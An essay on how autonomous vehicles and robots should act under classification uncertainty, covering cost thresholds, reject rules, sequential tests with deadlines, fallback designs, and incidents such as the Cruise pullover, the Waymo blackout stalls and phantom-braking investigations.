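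Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act on the less probable class. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also notes that standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which is correct only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Having a car act on its classifier's top label is therefore correct only if hitting a person is no worse than stopping needlessly.

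$C_{miss}$ includes only the harm that a response would have prevented. If the car is already so close that braking would only halve the harm to a person, $C_{miss}$ is 500, not 1,000.

### When a better label is worth nothing

Suppose the label keeps switching between dog, cyclist and child, with these costs:

| | Dog | Cyclist | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

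Braking is better in every column, so holding speed can't be the right choice, whatever the probabilities of these labels. Elkan calls this row dominance. If one option does at least as badly as another whatever the true class, there is no reason to choose it. The car should therefore brake even if the label keeps changing. At Tempe, braking was the better response to a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object once it was heading into the car's lane.

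Further classification doesn't help choose between braking and holding speed here, but it may help with the next choice, such as whether to steer around the object. The result also depends on which possibilities are listed. If the shape could be steam, the table needs another column, and braking may no longer be the best choice in every column.

Adding the bag back gives a label some value, but the cost rule limits it. With a 95% chance of a bag, braking now has an expected cost of 0.95 units, which is the most a perfect label could save. Suppose waiting for the label raises the chance of hitting a person, if one is there, by $q$. Waiting then adds an expected cost of $0.05 \times 1{,}000 \times q$, which exceeds 0.95 when $q$ is above 1.9%. So the car should not wait even for a perfect classifier if the delay adds two percentage points to that chance.

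Labels are much more useful when they call for opposite responses and there is time to get them. Suppose a car is doing 110 km/h on a motorway with a truck close behind, and an object 200 metres ahead is 90% likely to be an empty cardboard box and 10% likely to be a steel block. If it is a box, the car should hold its speed, because braking hard could cause the truck to hit it from behind, a risk counted here as 100 units of harm. If it is a block, the car should brake hard, because hitting it would cause 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 90 units for braking hard now and 100 for holding speed. A correct label would prevent 90 units of expected harm compared with braking now, and the car can wait 4.4 seconds for it and still stop in time by braking at 7 m/s², so it should wait for the label.

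### The option of giving no label

The rejection rule mentioned earlier comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. If a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $t$, the classifier should reject an input when

$$\max_k p_k < 1 - t$$

In the first example, the classifier's output for the shape was 67% bag, 24% dog and 9% child, so the label "bag" had a 33% chance of being wrong. The classifier should reject the shape if a rejection is a fifth as bad as a wrong label, but answer "bag" if a rejection is half as bad.

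Chow also showed that an engineer can calculate the error rate from the share of inputs rejected at each value of $t$, without checking any labels. Lowering $t$ from 0.20 to 0.19 additionally rejects the inputs whose top label has a 19 to 20% chance of being wrong. If these make up 1% of all inputs, rejecting them removes errors on about 0.2% of all inputs.

Both results require correct probabilities, and $1 - \max_k p_k$ is the chance of an error only if the true class is on the list. The tumbleweed in the earlier example got a softmax probability of 99.8% for "bag", so Chow's rule would accept that label unless it were set to reject labels with an estimated error chance as low as 0.2%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that even with known classes, the rule is no longer the best one if the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate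 threshold for each class.

Chow's rule also assumes that a rejection has a fixed cost. *Learning with Rejection* gives ordering more medical tests and passing a phone call to a human agent as examples, and a fixed cost is a reasonable approximation for both. A car loses very little by rejecting an input when the object is 200 metres away, but at 20 metres it may have no good response left.

### Adding up evidence before a deadline

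So far the probabilities have stood still, but a car gets new pictures all the time. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed a test for evidence that arrives piece by piece. After $n$ observations, it computes

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

where $f_1(x_i)$ is the probability of observation $x_i$ if the shape is a child and $f_0(x_i)$ is its probability if the shape is a bag. The test stops with "child" when the sum reaches an upper limit and with "bag" when it reaches a lower one. In between, it takes another observation.

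Suppose each picture of a child has a 70% chance of looking childlike, and each picture of a bag has a 30% chance. The sum rises by a fixed amount for each childlike picture and falls by the same amount for each baglike one. If the test stops once one kind leads by six, it gives the wrong answer about 0.6% of the time and needs 15 pictures on average. A test with the number of pictures fixed in advance would need about 35 for the same accuracy. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that when there are exactly two fully specified alternatives, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

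At ten pictures a second, 15 pictures take 1.5 seconds. The car can wait 1.9 seconds before it must brake, so the average test would finish in time, but about 23% of tests would not. The example also treats each picture as independent, so it overstates how much information real pictures provide. A bag that looks like a child in one picture will probably look like a child in the next, because the two are taken from almost the same angle in the same light.

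In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu added a deadline to the sequential test. Their model assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, a small penalty to each moment of delay, and a penalty of at least 0.5 to missing the deadline. They proved that the confidence needed to stop should fall as the deadline approaches, until waiting is no longer worthwhile at any level of confidence. When the deadline is uncertain, the required confidence should start falling earlier.

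This model treats both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad, so the best choice at the last moment is the more likely hypothesis. If one is worse than the other, the choice depends instead on a probability threshold set by how bad each one is. A car that reaches 1.9 seconds with the shape still at 5% should brake.

If the car knew exactly when its last chance to brake would come, and could only brake hard or not at all, it would lose nothing by classifying until then. The case for responding first therefore depends partly on not knowing that deadline. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, the 1.9 seconds shrink to 1.1. The deadline can also depend on what the shape is, since a child may run towards the car but a bag on a still day will not. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) points out that earlier models assumed the deadline was independent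 of the true hypothesis, which is a poor assumption here.

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called early classification of time series, in which a system receives a signal over time and chooses when to commit to a label. *Alert* (2025) defines the system's loss as a trade-off between a penalty for a wrong label and a delay penalty $C_d(t)$, which depends on the time $t$ when the system commits.

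Renault and Cornuéjols (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, gradually buried artificial signals in noise while several systems kept learning. Their own system learned when to stop and what to answer together. Once noise had reduced its accuracy to nearly that of guessing, it switched to answering almost at once, since waiting only added delay. Its total penalty for errors and delay was 36.2, compared with 46.1 for a system that kept updating its classifier but not its stopping rule. This supports premise 1 for an object that the classifier will never recognize. But waiting for the whole signal carried only a quarter of the penalty for an error. The penalty for delay also rose steadily, whereas a car's delay does little harm for a while and then suddenly a great deal.

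### Slowing down to buy time

A car can do more than brake hard or hold its speed. If it starts slowing gently as soon as it detects the shape, shedding 2 metres per second of speed every second, it postpones the moment at which it must brake hard:

| | Hold speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the car must brake hard | 1.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Speed at that moment | 50 km/h | 24 km/h |
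| Speed on reaching the shape, if it never brakes hard | 50 km/h | 21 km/h |

The gentle response nearly doubles the time available to classify the shape. It also limits the damage if the classifier never produces a useful answer. If the shape turns out after 1.9 seconds to be a bag, the car will have slowed to about 36 km/h and can speed up again, having lost a second or two.

Each response has its own threshold for the probability of danger. Suppose needless gentle slowing does 1 unit of harm, a needless hard stop in traffic does 100, and a collision does 1,000. Slowing is then worthwhile as a first step towards avoiding a collision even when the probability of danger is very low, while a hard stop needs a probability above 9.1%. At 5%, the car should slow down now and keep looking. As it slows, a hard stop becomes less risky for the traffic behind, so the threshold for braking hard may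 fall.

*Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, by Nesse, applies similar reasoning to the body's graded defences, such as fever and coughing. A stronger defence puts more burden on the body but reduces the harm from the threat, by a lot at first and then by less and less. The best level is where the burden added by a little more defence would equal the harm it prevents. In one of Nesse's example curves, falling three units short of that level adds about five times as much to the total of burden and harm as overshooting it by three units, so a body unsure of the right level should err towards more. Erring towards less is better when an excessive response is itself dangerous. Very high fever can cause seizures, and very hard braking can cause a pile-up.

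### The smoke detector principle

Johnson (2013) observes that engineers set smoke alarms to go off "too often" because a few alarms over burnt toast are better than silence in a fire. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies this idea to evolved defences. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should run if the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. This is the same threshold as before, because running uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. Failing to run from a lion is therefore 9,900 calories worse than running, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is also 1%.

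Nesse's conclusion that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower, and it depends on how well the animal can tell lions from other things by sound.

Nesse's earlier article has a fuller calculation. In it, a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a response, and danger lies behind 10% of noises. Noises from danger are two standard deviations louder on average, but the two kinds overlap in loudness. The best threshold for responding catches 99.96% of the dangers, and 89% of responses are false alarms. An animal that responded less often would save some energy but lose more than it saved.

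If the separation doubles to four standard deviations, the share of alarms that are false falls to 65%. The animal now flees from about 21% of harmless noises, down from 91%, which is a larger gain than Nesse suggests by calling it only a little better. Better recognition can make a cautious system much easier to live with, and that is a good reason to improve classifiers even for people who want cars to respond before they classify.

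By this principle, a high share of false alarms is not in itself evidence that an alarm is badly set, though any particular alarm may be. If nine out of ten of a car's stops are for bags, it may be following the best possible rule or it may have a poor detector. Telling which requires knowing the base rate and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Probabilities for unfamiliar things

Applying the threshold for acting requires a probability, and classifiers are least reliable on unrecognized inputs. If the software estimates a 0.01% chance that an object is a person when it should estimate 5%, the car will hold its speed.

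When one mistake is much worse than the other, the decision has some protection against errors in the probability estimate. With a threshold of 0.1%, any estimate from 0.1% to 100% leads to braking, so an estimate of 5% could be fifty times too high and braking would still be right. But the decision can then depend on whether a probability is 0.01% or 0.5%, and such small probabilities are hard to tell apart even for familiar objects.

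Elkan gives a formula for correcting a classifier's probabilities when it is trained with one base rate and used with another. Suppose half the ambiguous shapes in the training data were people, but only 1 in 100 on the road is a person. A 5% probability that a shape is a person then becomes about 0.05%, which is below the threshold, and the car should no longer brake. The formula assumes that people and bags look the same on the road as they did in training, an assumption that an unfamiliar input breaks.

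Under a worst-case rule, the car uses no probabilities and picks the response whose worst outcome is least bad. Needless braking does at most 1 unit of harm and holding speed could do 1,000, so the car brakes. But it also brakes for every leaf, because the rule doesn't account for how unlikely it is that a leaf is a child. A less strict version uses a range of probabilities and brakes if the top of the range is above the threshold. That works for familiar things. For an unfamiliar one, a range that reflected the real uncertainty would nearly always reach above 0.1%, so the car would still brake for almost everything it did not recognize.

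*How to sample and when to stop sampling* (2022) gives a more refined worst-case rule for choosing between two treatments while limiting the largest possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. The best policy is to stop testing when the average difference between the treatments, multiplied by the number of observations, passes a fixed threshold. This protects against uncertainty about how good each treatment is, but not against possibilities that nobody considered.

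### Extreme imagined harms

The cost rule seems to justify any precaution against a harm that is bad enough. Suppose someone imagines that a bag in the road might hold a bomb, and puts the chance at one in a million and the harm at 10 million units. The expected harm is 10 units, ten times the harm of a needless stop, so the rule would require the car to brake for every bag.

Nesse calls the smoke detector principle a biological version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Nesse's everyday example of possibly excessive caution is the ban many towns place on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will use a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000, and Nesse suggests that towns might be safer if they charged for those spaces and gave the money to the fire department.

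One reply is to cap the harm assigned to any single outcome. With a cap of 1,000 units, the imagined bomb has an expected harm of 0.001, and the car drives on. But a cap low enough to do this also makes a crash into a crowded bus stop count as no worse than a crash into one person. The cap doesn't correct invented probabilities either. Someone who puts the chance of a bomb at 1% still gets an expected harm of 10 units.

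It also helps to consider the extreme harms that could follow from acting as well as from not acting. A sudden stop, for example, might have a tiny chance of sending a fuel tanker into a queue of traffic. The two guesses don't cancel exactly, but once both are counted, neither can decide the question without evidence about how often such harm happens.

### When one alarm affects the next

The threshold treats each alarm as a separate event, but people remember false alarms. *The Problem of False Alarms* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a writer named Smith, who argued that the tornado sirens in Joplin, Missouri, had sounded needlessly so often that residents were "unwittingly being trained to NOT act".

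$C_{FA}$ can include lost trust if someone can estimate it. Suppose each needless stop has a 1-in-100 chance of making an owner switch the system off, and the system would otherwise prevent harm worth 100 units over the car's life. This raises $C_{FA}$ from 1 unit to 2, and the threshold rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Suppose instead that a city has 1,000 such cars, and each needless stop has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the city ban them all. $C_{FA}$ is then 101 units and the threshold is 9.2%, so the car should no longer brake for a shape with a 5% chance of being a person.

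Repeated decisions can reverse the standard theory's advice to flee more readily when predators are more likely. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that uses one unit of energy at every step and gains two if it forages. It dies if its energy runs out or if it forages when a predator is present, and it must store 10 units to breed. When the chance of a predator at each step rises from 5% to 20%, this animal should flee less readily, because the danger will still be there later, when the animal will be hungrier and have less choice.

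The reversal depends on each response leaving the animal worse off for the next decision. Trimmer and colleagues note that if fleeing used up no reserves, the standard result would return. The reversal also weakens when danger comes and goes, because waiting then helps. A car that slows for a moment is usually no worse prepared for the next hazard, so the model applies better to systems whose responses wear out users' patience than to those that only lose a few seconds.

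Designers can also adjust the threshold based on what happened after each alarm. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial signals while changing the relative penalties for error and delay. Most of the stopping rules that learned from the penalties they incurred adapted well, and simple rules did much better if they gave less weight to old results.

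This approach has three problems on the road. First, some of those methods require data on how the signal would have continued, so they work only if acting does not change what follows, and braking does change it. After braking, the car can often drive closer and confirm that the shape was a bag, but it cannot learn whether a child would have stepped out of the way.

Serious dangers are also rare. To show with 95% confidence that a certain kind of shape is dangerous less than 0.1% of the time, an engineer needs to observe about 3,000 examples and find none dangerous, and by then the kind is no longer unfamiliar to the fleet. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026) notes in its review of the field that some newer methods use past data to limit the accuracy lost by deciding early. These limits hold only while new cases resemble the old ones.

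A rule that keeps learning can also learn the wrong thing. In another of Renault and Cornuéjols's tests, the meaning of the two classes occasionally changed abruptly. Their system drifted towards always deciding early, probably because the effects of successive updates piled up. A car that drifted this way would end up reacting to everything or to nothing, depending on which answer it had learned to give early.

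## Fallback responses and when they cause harm

Premise 4 is that some response is acceptable whatever the input turns out to be. Gentle slowing is the most plausible example, but a car that keeps slowing eventually stops, and it may then block an ambulance. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was performing a maneuver its designers had meant to reduce risk.

### The minimal risk condition

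When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's reference text on driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes it as a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible, and that J3016 leaves safety outside its scope. Both a car parked at the kerb and one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night can qualify.

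A vehicle can slow, stop where it is or look for somewhere better, and none of these is safe everywhere:

| Response | Works well | Does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | On most roads, if the car does it gently | On a railway crossing, which the car should clear quickly |
| Stop in the lane | On a quiet street | On a fast road, or in the way of a fire engine |
| Pull over | Beside a clear shoulder | With someone under the car or beside it |
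| Land (for a drone) | In an empty field | On a busy road or a burning roof |
| Hand over to a person | With time to spare and an attentive person | In an emergency |

A machine that hands over control to a person still needs one of the other responses, because it has to do something until the person takes over. If a remote helper needs five seconds to connect, a car that holds 50 km/h in the meantime travels 70 metres and ends up 30 metres past the shape in its lane.

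Sinha and colleagues say that engineers should have to show that a fallback adds no hazards of its own. Three of them later built a controller around that requirement. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) criticizes earlier designs for naively assuming that a fallback such as handing over to a human is always safe.

### Planning the fallback in advance

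Model predictive control (MPC) is a common way of steering machines. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC adds a second plan, for use if the machine's vision fails:

1. Engineers decide how large an error in the vision network's estimates the controller can tolerate. Anything larger counts as a failure.
2. They choose a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without its vision.
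3. At every step, the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite any wind or tolerable vision error, and it may use only measurements that remain reliable, such as speed. Both plans begin with the same action, so the machine can still complete the fallback after taking it.
4. A monitor scores how unusual the camera's input looks. If the score crosses a threshold, the controller ignores the vision network and carries out the rest of the fallback it calculated one step earlier, when the vision still seemed sound.

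Formally, $X_R$ is a recovery set if

$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and every allowed } w$$

Here $x$ is the machine's state, $g(x)$ the measurements that are still reliable, $\pi_R$ the rule the machine follows during recovery, $w$ a disturbance such as wind, and $f$ the function that gives the next state. Once the machine is in the set, it stays there. A drone sitting in a field with its rotors off meets the definition, regardless of its camera's output.

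To set the monitor's threshold, engineers take test runs in which the vision failed and record the score at the first moment of failure in each. Suppose they have 99 such scores and will accept a 10% chance of missing a failure. The alarm then sounds when the current score reaches the ninth lowest of the 99. If new failures resemble the old ones, a new failure's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has about a 9% chance of being below the threshold. The general bound on the chance of a miss is $\delta + 1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of recorded failures and $\delta$ is a setting the engineers choose (9% here). The bound holds even if the score is a poor indicator of failure, but the alarm then sounds more often.

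The researchers first simulated a drone that had to cross a road on its way to a goal. The recovery set was the ground on either side. The drone slowed down, keeping a landing on the near side possible, until it found a plan that would get it safely to the far side. Another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the vision had failed, crash-landed on the road. So a fallback can impose a cost even when nothing goes wrong, in this case a slower crossing. (The researchers gave the drone a perfect monitor, so this was a test of the planning alone.)

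One study tested a whole system, including its fallback, on an aircraft taxiing in a realistic flight simulator. The vision network had trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the tests added bad weather such as rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The study used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With the permitted failure rate set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that ended in a fallback would otherwise have ended in failure. Even with the permitted rate set at 5%, the aircraft almost never braked when its vision was working.

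These 2023 results were good, but the simulated task was easy for a fallback because braking on an empty runway does no harm. Braking might cause harm if another plane were about to land. The guarantee also holds only if conditions in use are like those in calibration, and here both sets of runs used the same mix of weather. That mix included snow, so the alarm was set using snowy runs even though snow was new to the vision network. The system also could not return to normal operation after a fallback, so one false alarm would end the trip.

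### Recovery on a working robot

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested prepared recoveries on a real robot as well as a simulated one. A vision-language model monitors the robot through cameras and estimates which phase of the task the robot is in, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is finished. If the model detects a failure, the control software starts a recovery that engineers defined in advance.

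| | Sorting tools, simulated | Packing reels, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures that occurred | 12 | 18 |
| Failures caught | 11 | 15 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 | 13 |
| Recoveries triggered needlessly | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 39 | 35 |

With so few failures, the true detection rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 62% to nearly 100% for the simulated robot and from 59% to 96% for the real one. Even with no needless recoveries in forty trials, the true rate could be about 1 in 14. The monitor had also trained on labeled examples of both tasks, so the trials reveal little about unforeseen kinds of failure. On a deliberately harder set of recordings, its average precision for detecting failures was 0.72, and it fell to 0.46 when the monitor trained on about half as many labeled examples.

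The researchers also faced the problem that delayed braking at Tempe, changing labels. One ordinary vision-language model, trained to label the latest moment of each clip, wrongly changed its phase label between about 15% of neighboring observations. Training it on every moment, with a penalty for inconsistent answers, reduced this to 5%. Stable labels matter because the control software uses them to track progress through the task.

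The monitor takes about a fifth of a second to respond, which is fast enough for a dropped reel. A robot packing reels can also usually stop for a moment without endangering anyone, so success here is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a car in traffic.

### The Cruise pullover

Cruise's robotaxi made two automatic responses within a few seconds in October 2023, and only the first suited the situation. Koopman assembled this sequence from the engineering report that Cruise had commissioned from Exponent:

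| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software correctly labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software registers wheel slip and starts a gradual stop |
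| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The first response supports acting before classifying. The software was losing track of the pedestrian, but it still detected something in the road ahead, and Koopman reports that it braked because this might be a person. However, it braked late, and would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

The second response, the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, depended on the software's mislabeling of the impact as a side collision. According to Cruise, it also depended on who else was involved and how severe the impact seemed. One reason to prefer pulling over was that city officials had clashed with Cruise over cars that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. But the car started moving again only a twentieth of a second after stopping, and reached 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds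 of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

The maneuver might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit in an order alleging that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. The law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's transport regulator quotes the order. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur for the same reason once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and changed the software so that it would have kept the car stationary in this situation.

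Better recognition of the type of collision would have prevented the dragging, as would a cruder rule that the car stays put after any collision until a person has checked. Koopman similarly argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving, because its software had recent evidence that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

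### When many cars wait for help at once

A fallback that waits for a person's answer works only if someone answers. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars have a kind of fallback for dark signals, which is to treat them as four-way stops. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

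Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. (A summary of a later city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which probably confuses stops with cars.)

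The harm fell mostly on people outside the cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describe an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Other Waymo cars obstructed crews at two fires, including the fire that had caused the blackout, and one public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but it does identify these specific incidents.

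Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car, and a short calculation shows how it fails for a fleet. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and ten remote workers take 30 seconds over each request. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute and receive about 13, so few cars wait long. Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask after every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 40 requests a minute, twice what the workers can answer. The queue grows until each car waits about 20 minutes for every 20 it drives, and half the fleet is standing still. (The real staffing is not public. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.)

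Stalled cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might have required moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately is poorly suited to working out that order.

Waymo said its confirmation rule dated from early deployment and that it was adapting the rule to the size of its fleet. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals surge, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. That should shorten the queue, but more cars will cross dark junctions without a human check, so the safety of this change depends on how well the cars handle those junctions alone. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants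 regulators to require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

A similar failure in China shows the danger of stopping in the lane. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of ring roads (*More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, The Next Web, 2026). Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police said that nobody was hurt, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentioned videos of other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars. According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops. The cars had not encountered an unrecognized input, so the incident is evidence about the fallback but not about what should trigger it.

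### Choosing a fallback

A good fallback has to be available in time. Fallback-Safe MPC ensures this by having the plan ready one step before the alarm. Requesting help from remote staff doesn't ensure it, because the wait depends on how many other cars need help.

A fallback response should also be reversible. A car that stays put after a collision can still pull over a minute later, but if it pulls over immediately and drags someone, nobody can undo the harm. Fallbacks are often easier to reverse in software. For example, if a monitor blocks a coding agent's command, the agent can still try another.

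The fallback response must also be harmless to people outside the machine, whom designers can overlook if they focus on the machine and its passengers. It must also remain tolerable when many machines use it at once, which designers could test by simulating the whole fleet falling back within the same hour. SFMTA has asked the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet.

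The conditions for a safe fallback can conflict. A self-driving car can stop in its lane quickly and easily reverse that decision, but stopping there obstructs other people, especially when many cars do it. Pulling over keeps the road clear but takes longer, and the car must first confirm that the space beside it is free. Slowing down first avoids part of this conflict because the car can still do either.

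A system needs some classification to choose a fallback when each option does harm in a situation where the other is safer. Suppose that after a collision in a traffic lane, staying put does 10 units of expected harm if nobody is under the car, because another vehicle may hit it, and pulling over does 1,000 units if somebody is. To minimize expected harm, the car should stay put if the chance of a person underneath is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the car has just lost track of a pedestrian directly in front of it, the chance is far above that threshold, whether the impact was frontal or from the side. The car therefore needs some information about the situation, but much less than Cruise's software tried to determine. On a railway crossing with a train coming, staying put might also do 1,000 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The car can use a map to detect that it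 is on a crossing, but if someone might also be underneath, no option is acceptable.

Much of this classification can happen in advance. The simulated drone could avoid landing on the road because the researchers had already marked which ground was safe, and FORTRESS rules out retreats that resemble a named harm. Waymo's blackout marking lets staff classify a situation once and apply the result to every car in the area. It is harder to choose a response in the moment from a machine's own estimate of its uncertainty. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) call interventions triggered by uncertainty "immature" and list the choice of intervention as a direction for further research.

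Premise 4 is therefore strongest for the first moments of a response. Easing off the accelerator is acceptable for nearly anything that might be in the road, and it leaves the car's other options open. But no single stopping place or action after stopping is acceptable in nearly every case, so a car needs several fallbacks and enough information about its surroundings to choose among them.

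## What false alarms cost on the road

Even a gentle, needless slowdown can surprise the driver behind, but premise 5 holds that such false alarms do less expected harm than delay. US safety records allow a partial test of that claim because millions of vehicles already brake automatically, and some brake needlessly. Regulators have collected few reports of crashes from needless braking in cars, but more in heavy trucks. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) appears to prevent far more car crashes than its false alarms cause. But it is designed to brake hard only when a crash is imminent, and most of its measured benefit comes from stopping for other vehicles, which are familiar objects.

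### Three investigations of phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a vehicle slows for an obstacle that isn't there. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on June 29, 2026. By then it had 1,182 reports of its own and 25,731 from Tesla, or 25,900 without duplicates. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists no crashes, injuries or deaths among them. (It also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, which may mean that many reports came from the same cars.)

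The fault affected Tesla's adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. NHTSA treats it as separate from AEB. A car at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the slowdown by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard. The gap between the cars and the vehicles behind them had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had changed the software in early 2022. The agency said that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars free of defects. It also said that complaints rose around a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so the number of reports partly reflects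 publicity.

Daimler's trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks from the 2017 to 2022 model years, whose AEB may misidentify an object and stop the truck unexpectedly. Of the 347 separate reports NHTSA reviewed, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. NHTSA says only that these reports "may relate to the alleged defect", so needless braking may not have caused all 24 crashes. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph.

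The design of the system seems to matter. Trucks of the same models and years had a significantly lower rate of claims with a different AEB system, Wabco OnGuard, than with any version of Detroit Assurance. In October 2025, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The case was still open on May 27, 2026, when the agency gave Daimler more time to answer some of its questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01*, NHTSA, 2026).

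Honda's cars are a useful comparison because they have the same kind of fault as the trucks but are passenger vehicles like the Teslas. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*, NHTSA has also moved its Honda investigation to an engineering analysis. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood AEB and its limits, and its dealers told owners that the braking was normal. Some of the reports may therefore describe correct braking for a hazard the driver had not noticed.

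| | Tesla | Honda | Daimler trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of braking | Cruise-control slowdown | Emergency braking | Emergency braking |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 295,125 | About 250,000 |
| Reports | 25,900 | 475 | 347 |
| Reports involving a crash | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| Share of reports involving a crash | 0% | 0.6% | 6.9% |

People are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, so the true share of false alarms that end in a crash is probably lower than these figures. The gap between Honda and Daimler may also partly reflect differences in who reports problems, since a truck driver who briefly loses 5 mph may never mention it.

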